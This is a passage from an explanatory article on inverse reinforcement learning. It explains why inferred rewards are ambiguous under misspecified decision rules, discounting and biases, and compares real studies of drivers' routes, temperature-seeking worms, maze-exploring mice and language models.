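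In the version of softmax used for the two-place agent, the agent expects its own future lapses. An observer who mistakes one version of softmax for the other can infer a preference the agent doesn't have. Suppose that an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 and a temperature of 1 can enter a corridor with one door or a hall with ten, and all the doors lead to the same reward. The smoothed maximum makes the hall worth log 10, or 2.3, more than the corridor, so the agent enters the hall 76% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational agent would enter each half the time, so an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality will conclude that the agent enjoys being in the hall.

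A yes-or-no test can't distinguish small errors from large ones, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure a distance between rewards. They remove whatever shaping and S′-redistribution can change, then scale what remains to a standard length. The plain numerical difference would be misleading because gaps of 0.04 and −0.04 between A and B, for example, are close but represent opposite preferences.

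An agent with a gap of 0.04 presses button 1 at A 50.5% of the time, and one with a gap of −0.04 presses it 49.5% of the time. A deviation of one percentage point from the assumed rule can therefore produce the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. The error may do little harm if the agent is nearly indifferent. But an agent with strong preferences and a high temperature behaves in the same way, and the error could be serious for that agent.

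Skalse and Abate report in their longer article that even a mild error in the discount factor can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. As with a wrong transition model, the cause is that behaviour does not fully determine the reward. They define potential shaping relative to a particular discount factor, so a change to the reward that cancels under one discount factor no longer cancels under another. Suppose an observer assumes a discount factor of 0.51 for the two-place agent, when the true value is 0.5. Under the assumed value, the reward formula with v(A) = 1,000 and v(B) = 0 reproduces the 80% frequencies exactly. Under the true value, the same reward is equivalent to the logarithm of the policy with a penalty of 10 for every arrival at A, and an agent with this reward would almost always go to B.

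A reward that depends only on place doesn't leave this freedom, but it didn't protect the observer of the two prizes. Recovering the reward from behaviour under two discount factors doesn't solve the problem either, because the observer has to know both factors.

### Human errors

People may not have a single discount factor. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people's choices better. A common version divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, so its value falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

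Steinhardt and Evans describe an observer who assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward whose size the observer doesn't know and which is slightly smaller if she finishes late. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never. After watching Alice put it off for six days, the observer is very confident that she cares less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she finishes on the last day, the observer's estimate returns to about where it started, because only a great deal of noise could explain the whole sequence.

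Steinhardt and Evans's alternative observer, who allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. Suppose Alice divides the value of each outcome by 1 plus the number of days until it arrives. Doing the work has a value of −1, and finishing has a value of 2.5, which arrives the day after she works. Working today is then worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her, while working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. On the last day she can no longer wait, so she does the work, because 0.25 is better than nothing. An observer who knows this rule can infer from her behaviour that finishing is worth between 2 and 3.

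Assuming the wrong bias can be as harmful as ignoring bias. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that the student is biased toward immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

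Forgetting doesn't fit the usual rules either. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, somebody keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them, and an algorithm infers from the key presses that they want to reset passwords. Steinhardt and Evans also point out that a wrong explanation can predict almost all of a person's behaviour. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100, an observer who thinks they enjoy boring work will be right 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal but makes a few small mistakes about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately.

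An agent's errors can help an observer infer its rewards if the observer knows the rule behind them. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole. A rational agent moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its direction shows which reward it values more. Skalse and Abate note that the same paper found large errors in the inferred reward when the observer assumed the wrong rule, and smaller errors as the assumed rule got closer to the agent's actual one.

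### Limits on the loss instead of a rule

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a full decision rule. They combine records from several imperfect agents that share a reward. For each agent k, the observer declares a limit εₖ on how much it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. A reward r is feasible if it satisfies

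(best achievable value under r) − (value of agent k's behaviour under r) ≤ εₖ, for every agent k.

A limit of zero amounts to assuming that the agents are perfectly optimal. With a higher limit, the observer doesn't need to know why the agents fall short of optimal behaviour or how their errors are distributed.

Suppose the two-place agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in its preferred place and 0 for each step in the other. If it prefers A, its 80% habit falls short of the maximum reward by an average of 0.2 per step. If it prefers B, the shortfall is 0.8. A limit of 0.5 on the shortfall therefore keeps the preference for A and excludes the preference for B. A limit of 0.1 would exclude both, and a limit of 1 would exclude neither. The right limit depends on the agent's true reward, so the observer needs another source for the limit, such as an independent assessment of the agent's skill.

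Adding an agent either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new agent's limit is below α/m. Here α is the share of its discounted time that the new agent spends on combinations of state and action missing from the earlier records, and m is the number of combinations in those records. For example, if the earlier agents covered ten combinations and the new one spends 30% of its discounted time on others, the set must shrink if the new agent's limit is below 0.03, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1.

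They also give two conditions for recovering rewards that make the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. The first is that some mixture of the agents' behaviour comes close to optimal behaviour and the limits are small. The second is that, for every seriously wrong reward, some agent's limit is tight enough to rule it out, even if no agent is nearly optimal. Looser limits are less likely to rule out the true reward, but they also rule out fewer wrong ones.

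Kim and colleagues construct cases in which their guarantee becomes arbitrarily tight while two standard methods retain an error of fixed size. One assumes softmax choice with a separate temperature for each agent, and the other learns from a ranking of the agents. The new method also performed better in their experiments with grids and with training language models. However, a reward that is the same everywhere still satisfies every limit, so the observer needs a further criterion to choose a useful reward.

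### An agent that acts to teach

An agent that knows somebody is learning from it may behave differently than it would alone. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a game between a person and a robot. Both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. Because the robot will later act on what it has learned, the person can gain by giving up some reward now to make the demonstration more informative. In a navigation task, for example, someone acting alone would walk to the best spot and stay there, while a teacher might visit several good spots to show the robot where they are.

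An observer who expects ordinary behaviour will overestimate the agent's preference if the agent is teaching. If the two-place agent tries to make its preference for A clear by pressing the right button 95% of the time instead of its usual 80%, the ordinary softmax rule gives a gap of 5.89 instead of 2.77. Conversely, an observer who expects a lesson may take the agent's ordinary 80% for an exaggeration and infer a gap that is too small.

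## Which of the inputs do real studies have?

Studies of drivers, laboratory animals and language models have different gaps in their data, and researchers fill those gaps with assumptions. How much a gap matters depends on what the researchers want to use the inferred reward for. A rough description of drivers' preferences may be enough to recommend a good route, but not to forecast the effect of a new bridge.

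### Drivers choosing routes

The behaviour data in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) consisted of 110 million trips for training and another 10 million for testing. The average car trip covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments. Phones record positions, not turns, so the researchers reconstructed each route by matching noisy GPS readings to the road network. They also removed trips that were unusually long or contained loops, which may have excluded some drivers who prefer longer routes.

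The road network supplies the transition model. Each of its 200 million states is a road segment, each action is a turn, and a turn always leads to the same next segment. The study doesn't discount later rewards. A trip ends at its destination, so each destination creates a slightly different environment, but the rewards for the roads stay the same. A copied policy would need separate instructions for every destination, which is a practical reason to infer a reward instead. Once each segment has a reward, ordinary route-finding software can plan the route to a given destination.

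Even with so many destinations, potential shaping leaves the reward ambiguous. Suppose drivers dislike crossing a river eastwards as much as 5 extra minutes of driving, and enjoy crossing it westwards by the same amount. Every route from the west bank to the east bank then has the same net penalty, however often it crosses the river, and every route that ends on the bank where it started has none. The preference therefore doesn't affect which route drivers choose, so we can't infer it from their routes. It could affect whether they choose a shop on one bank or the other, but the data begin after they have chosen a destination.

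The biggest gap in the data is what the drivers knew. Google collected the trips while the app was giving directions, but the study's road features don't include the route the app suggested or the traffic at that moment. They include only fixed properties, such as distance, surface and speed limit, and a travel time estimated from past traffic. Barnes and colleagues say they would have liked to use up-to-date travel times but couldn't for engineering reasons.

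Suppose a main road takes 20 minutes on half of all days and 40 on the others, while a side road always takes 25. Drivers who can see the traffic on their phones choose the faster road each day, so they use each road half the time. An observer who knows only the average times sees them use a 30-minute road as often as a 25-minute one, and concludes that they like something about the main road enough to accept 5 extra minutes. If the phones stopped showing traffic, this observer would expect no change, but most drivers would switch to the side road.

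The study also had to assume a decision rule. Its method assumes that drivers choose among all routes by softmax for a set number of turns, then follow the single best route. Ten turns worked best in tests, but the choice of rule made little difference to the predictions. In nine metropolitan areas, the most detailed version of the reward matched 50.3% of car trips with softmax for the first ten turns, 50.1% with softmax for the whole trip and 49.9% with softmax for only the first turn. The study calls its lead over the next-best method statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers, such as mopeds and scooters.

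The reported improvement of 16–24% in route quality combines two results. For cars worldwide, the share of trips matched exactly rose from 42.8% with Google's manually tuned costs to 49.6% with the inferred reward, an increase of about 16%. The average overlap between predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69% to 72%. The 24% is for two-wheelers in the nine metropolitan areas, since no worldwide data on them were available. "Route quality" here means how well the method predicted which route a driver took. Better predictions don't show that the method found the drivers' true reward, or that drivers would have been happier with the recommended routes.

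Most of the improvement came from giving each road segment its own number, which is why the reward has 360 million parameters. In the nine metropolitan areas, Google's manual costs matched 42.7% of car trips. A reward based only on general road features matched 45.5%, and one with a separate number for every segment matched 49.3%. A segment's own number can show that drivers use a road more than its features would suggest, but it doesn't explain why, and it gives no prediction for a road that hasn't been built.

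Some of these numbers correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the algorithm compensated with a large positive reward for driving through it. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open although flexible posts blocked it, and the algorithm gave that segment a large negative reward. Both corrections improve the recommendations, but the Spokane drivers had no particular dislike of the road. If the city removed the posts, they might use it, but recommendations based on the inferred reward would still avoid it.

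*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) distinguishes tests of prediction, which use new trips on the same network, from tests of transfer, which use trips on another network. Testing whether a method recovers preferences requires either an actual intervention, such as a new toll, or simulated data from a known reward. Tran and colleagues also point out that analysts don't know which routes a traveller considered. The data therefore can't distinguish a driver who dislikes a short cut from one who has never heard of it.

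### Worms on a temperature gradient

*Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues, 2018) came closer to Russell's list, because it defined the state by what the animal could sense. The study used *C. elegans*, a tiny worm that learns to associate temperature with food. On a plate that is warmer at one end, worms that have been kept at 20°C with plenty of food head for 20°C, while worms that have been kept at 20°C without food avoid that temperature.

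The researchers tracked 80 to 150 worms at a time for an hour, on plates that ran from 14 to 20°C, 17 to 23°C or 20 to 26°C. As in the firefly task, they reconstructed the sensory input, here by calculating from each worm's position the temperature it was experiencing and how fast that temperature was changing. These two numbers formed the state, which left out the worm's position because a worm doesn't know where on the plate it is. The researchers included the rate of change because a pair of sensory neurons called AFD was already known to respond to it.

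They had no list of actions. Instead, they assumed that a worm has passive dynamics, P(s′ | s), which describe how its state would change if it made no effort to go anywhere in particular. The worm can change these probabilities, but the more it changes them, the more effort it has to make. The best behaviour is then

π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp(v(s′)),

where v is the value of the next state and ∝ means "proportional to". The observer can estimate v by comparing where the worm goes with where it would have drifted, and can then calculate the reward from v.

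The result depends on getting the drift right. Suppose the two-place agent chose in this way and went to A 80% of the time. If it would drift to each place half the time without trying, A's value would be 1.39 higher than B's. If it would drift to A 80% of the time, the same record would show no preference. Yamaguchi and colleagues couldn't observe a worm with no goals, so they assumed that it would keep to its course, with some random variation. They chose the amount of variation that best predicted the worms' behaviour. The part of Russell's environment model that covers the agent's body was therefore an assumption, which they adjusted using the same kind of data that they used to infer the reward.

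For fed worms, the inferred value was highest at a steady 20°C. Below 20°C, the value was higher when the worm was warming up, and above 20°C, when it was cooling down. Fed worms also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, even far from 20°C. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20°C than at the surrounding temperatures, and they avoided 20°C in the same way regardless of the rate of temperature change.

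Two of the checks tested how well the inferred values reproduced behaviour. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted the fed worms' next state better than one with temperature alone, and simulated worms that followed the inferred values gathered at around 20°C. In a third check, the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 artificial temperature records with the same kind of fluctuations but no strategy behind them. The two patterns from the fed worms were stronger than would be expected by chance.

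They also studied worms without particular neurons, which is an intervention on the sensory input. Removing the AFD neurons eliminated the effect of the rate of temperature change, as expected if those neurons detect it. But these worms also moved towards the cold, and the inferred value rose steadily as the temperature fell. Perhaps they had come to prefer the cold, or perhaps they still sought 20°C but perceived everything as too warm. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations, because it calculates the state from the measured temperature, which may no longer match what the worm senses.

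### Mice whose goals change

A single reward doesn't suit an animal that drinks, goes home and then explores. *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which ten thirsty mice could move freely between a cage and a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port that gave a drop at most once every 90 seconds. An infrared camera under the maze recorded where the mice went.

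*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used these data to infer several rewards and when each mouse switched between them. In this method, the probability of a switch can depend on where the mouse is, and the reward can depend on where it has just been. Each extra step of history multiplies the number of states by 127, so including one earlier position increases the maze's 127 states to 16,129.

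Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replaced this list of histories with a small neural network that keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step, the network gives a probability fₖ for each goal k. The algorithm combines this with how well the goal explains the mouse's move:

probability of goal k = fₖ πₖ(a | s) / Σ fⱼ πⱼ(a | s), summed over all goals j.

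Suppose the two-place agent sometimes prefers A and sometimes prefers B, and it presses button 1 at A. The probability of this press is 80% if the agent prefers A and 20% if it prefers B. If the network assigned each goal a probability of 50% before the press, the press raises the probability that the agent prefers A to 80%. If earlier behaviour had already raised that probability to 90%, the press raises it to 97%. Expectation maximisation then fits each goal's reward mainly to the steps where the agent probably had that goal.

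With three goals, Sheng and colleagues found one reward that leads the mouse to the water, one that leads it home and one with no clear target, which they call exploration. The method assumes that the mouse makes softmax choices under each goal and plans as if its current goal will last for ever. The researchers also need to know where each move leads, which is easy in a maze.

Nobody recorded what the mice perceived. Sheng and colleagues call the network's input an observation, but in the maze it consists only of the mouse's location and its move. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether mice relied on scent marks or other cues on the maze by rotating it 180 degrees after four mice had learned the way to the water. Three of them went straight to the right place before visiting the spot where such cues would have led them. The mice didn't depend on these cues, but they noticed the rotation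 and collected water less often for an hour or more.

Without the sensory input, the algorithm may infer a different goal when the animal only lacks information. At the start of the night, a mouse doesn't know where the water is, or even that there is any. A thirsty mouse searching for water takes the same kind of winding path as one exploring for its own sake. The 90-second wait creates a similar problem. A mouse that leaves after drinking may have stopped wanting water for the moment, or it may be just as thirsty and know that the port is empty. In the second case, its goal only seems to have changed because the observer left the condition of the port out of the state.

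The main check was again how well the method predicted behaviour. With one goal, the typical probability that the fitted model gave to a mouse's actual move in the test data was 42%. With three goals it was 52%, compared with 48% for the method of Ke and colleagues, and with six it was 59%. Sheng and colleagues chose three, although more goals gave better predictions, because the improvements became smaller after that and the maze had two obvious goals, water and home.

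These scores may also overstate the fit, because the network's input at each step includes the move at that step. Suppose someone fitted two goals to the ordinary two-place agent, whose goal never changes. If one goal favoured button 1 and the other button 2, the network could select whichever matched the press. The fit would be almost perfect but would show the agent constantly switching goals. In the maze, Sheng and colleagues added a penalty for rapid switching, which makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

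They also tested the method on simulated agents with known goals, in a grid where an agent becomes more likely to give up each time it meets a barrier. For agents that had given up, the method estimated how valuable each square was to the agent with an average error of 5.6, compared with 6.1 for the closest competitor. For agents still heading for their original target, they report an error of 2.4, compared with 2.1 for a simpler method with only one goal, although they write that their method was best for both goals.

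*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) checks its inferred rewards against data other than behaviour. Mice explored an open arena without any explicit reward while a sensor measured dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a part of the brain. The average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other.

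Even a perfect correlation might not identify the reward. According to a long-standing theory, dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected, r(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s). This error is the reward plus a potential-shaping term, and for a softmax agent with a temperature of 1, the error's average over next states is the logarithm of the policy. The two-place agent would have the same dopamine levels whether it liked its buttons or cared only about place, so measuring them wouldn't show which reward it had.

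### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is all the text so far, and an action is the choice of the next token. Adding that token to the text gives the next state, so the transition model is exact. The prompt, which is the text the language model responds to, serves as the sensory input and is easy to record. Behaviour is also easy to collect. If a language model answers a question with "yes" 80% of the time, 1,600 samples estimate this figure with a standard error of 1 percentage point. Some systems report the probabilities directly, which makes sampling unnecessary.

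An observer can also start the language model from any text, including text it would almost never write itself. This solves the problem of unvisited states, which is very difficult with animals.

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from people's judgements to score responses. The language model learns to produce responses with high scores, which serve as its reward. The rules the scoring model has learned are hard to inspect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that inverse reinforcement learning can help to reconstruct them, and cites Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) as an example.

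But the reward is still not unique. Suppose the language model chooses by softmax with a temperature of 1, without discounting, and nothing matters after the response ends. Adding up the reward formula from Cao and colleagues over a whole response y to a prompt x cancels all the values except the first:

R(x, y) = log π(y | x) + v(x).

The observer can therefore work out how much more one response to a prompt is worth than another. For the "yes" and "no" answers above, the difference is 1.39. The observer can't tell how the total is divided among the tokens, which would matter if somebody started cutting responses off halfway. The observer also can't compare prompts, because v(x) can be any number. For example, a language model's answers to questions about poetry and tax don't show which kind of question it would rather get.

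That comparison becomes important in a conversation, where a response can influence what the user asks next. The transition model is then no longer exact, because the next state depends on the user.

The observer can't change what adding a token does, but can do something similar to swapping the two-place agent's buttons. If a language model chooses option A over option B, the observer can swap the labels and ask again. A model that chose by content will now answer B, while one that favours the letter A will still answer A. But the two prompts are different states, and a reward that depends on the entire text could differ between them. To learn anything from the comparison, the observer has to assume that the same content has the same reward under both labels.

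The assumption about how the agent chooses is also doubtful. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict text, so many of its habits reflect what people usually write. Developers commonly add a penalty during reinforcement learning for moving too far from this starting model, π₀. The ideal result of such training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the formula for the worms, with the starting model in place of the passive dynamics.

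Suppose the trained language model says "yes" 80% of the time and β is 1. If the starting model said "yes" half the time, the training reward favoured "yes" by 1.39. If it already said "yes" 80% of the time, the reward was the same for both answers. If it said "yes" 95% of the time, the reward favoured "no" by 1.56. An observer needs the starting model to tell these cases apart. They can then recover the reward used in training, but only if training came close to its ideal result. The language model may not be trying to achieve that reward.

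An observer also lacks sensory input when they can't see a language model's system prompt, the instructions that a company places before the user's text, often without showing them to the user. Suppose a model is equally likely to recommend a train or a plane, but a railway company's system prompt makes it recommend the train 95% of the time. An observer who sees the users' questions but not the system prompt will infer a preference for trains of 2.94 on the same scale. If the company removed its instructions, the observer would still expect the model to recommend the train 95% of the time, but the true figure would be 50%. An observer who can write the system prompt can vary it at random and record it, like the experimenter who controls the cue in the two-box task, unless the provider adds text of its own.

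Some systems also reason before they answer and show users only the answer. The hidden reasoning consists of actions, so the observer's record of behaviour is incomplete too. The observer can still estimate how often each answer appears, but cannot tell which reasoning led to it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the potential for transparency through natural language as one reason for interest in language models. An observer can ask a language model, unlike a worm, what it is trying to achieve, but the reply comes from the same policy as every other response. The reply is therefore more behaviour to explain, not a separate measurement of the reward.

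Researchers who have the scoring model from training can compare the inferred reward with the one the developers used, which is a better test than any available for drivers or mice. The comparison is only meaningful between responses to the same prompt, because v(x) makes differences between prompts meaningless. Training a second language model on the inferred reward and checking that it behaves like the first is a weaker test, because the logarithm of the original policy would also pass.

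The table compares the inputs in the four settings. For drivers and mice, the main measure of success was how well the method predicted behaviour, which doesn't show that it found the true reward. The same is true of most of the checks on the worms.

| | Drivers | Worms | Mice | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 110 million trips, reconstructed from GPS | Positions over an hour | 119,000 moves in a maze | As many responses as the observer wants, sometimes with hidden reasoning |
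| Variety of circumstances | Many destinations | Three gradients, fed and starved worms, missing neurons | One maze | Any prompt |
| Sensory inputs | Missing | Temperature and its rate of change, reconstructed from position | Missing | The full prompt, unless part of it is hidden |
| Environment model | Road map, with some errors | Assumed drift with random variation | Layout of the maze | Exact within a response, unknown for the user's replies |
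| Assumption about choice | Softmax for some turns, then the best route | Reward weighed against effort | Softmax, as if the current goal will last | Softmax, often relative to a starting model |
| What the observer infers | A reward for each road segment | The value and reward of each sensory state | Three rewards and the times of switching | Differences in reward between responses to one prompt |
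| Main check | Exact match with new trips | Prediction of the next state, and removal of neurons | Probability given to moves in test data | Comparison with the training reward, if available |
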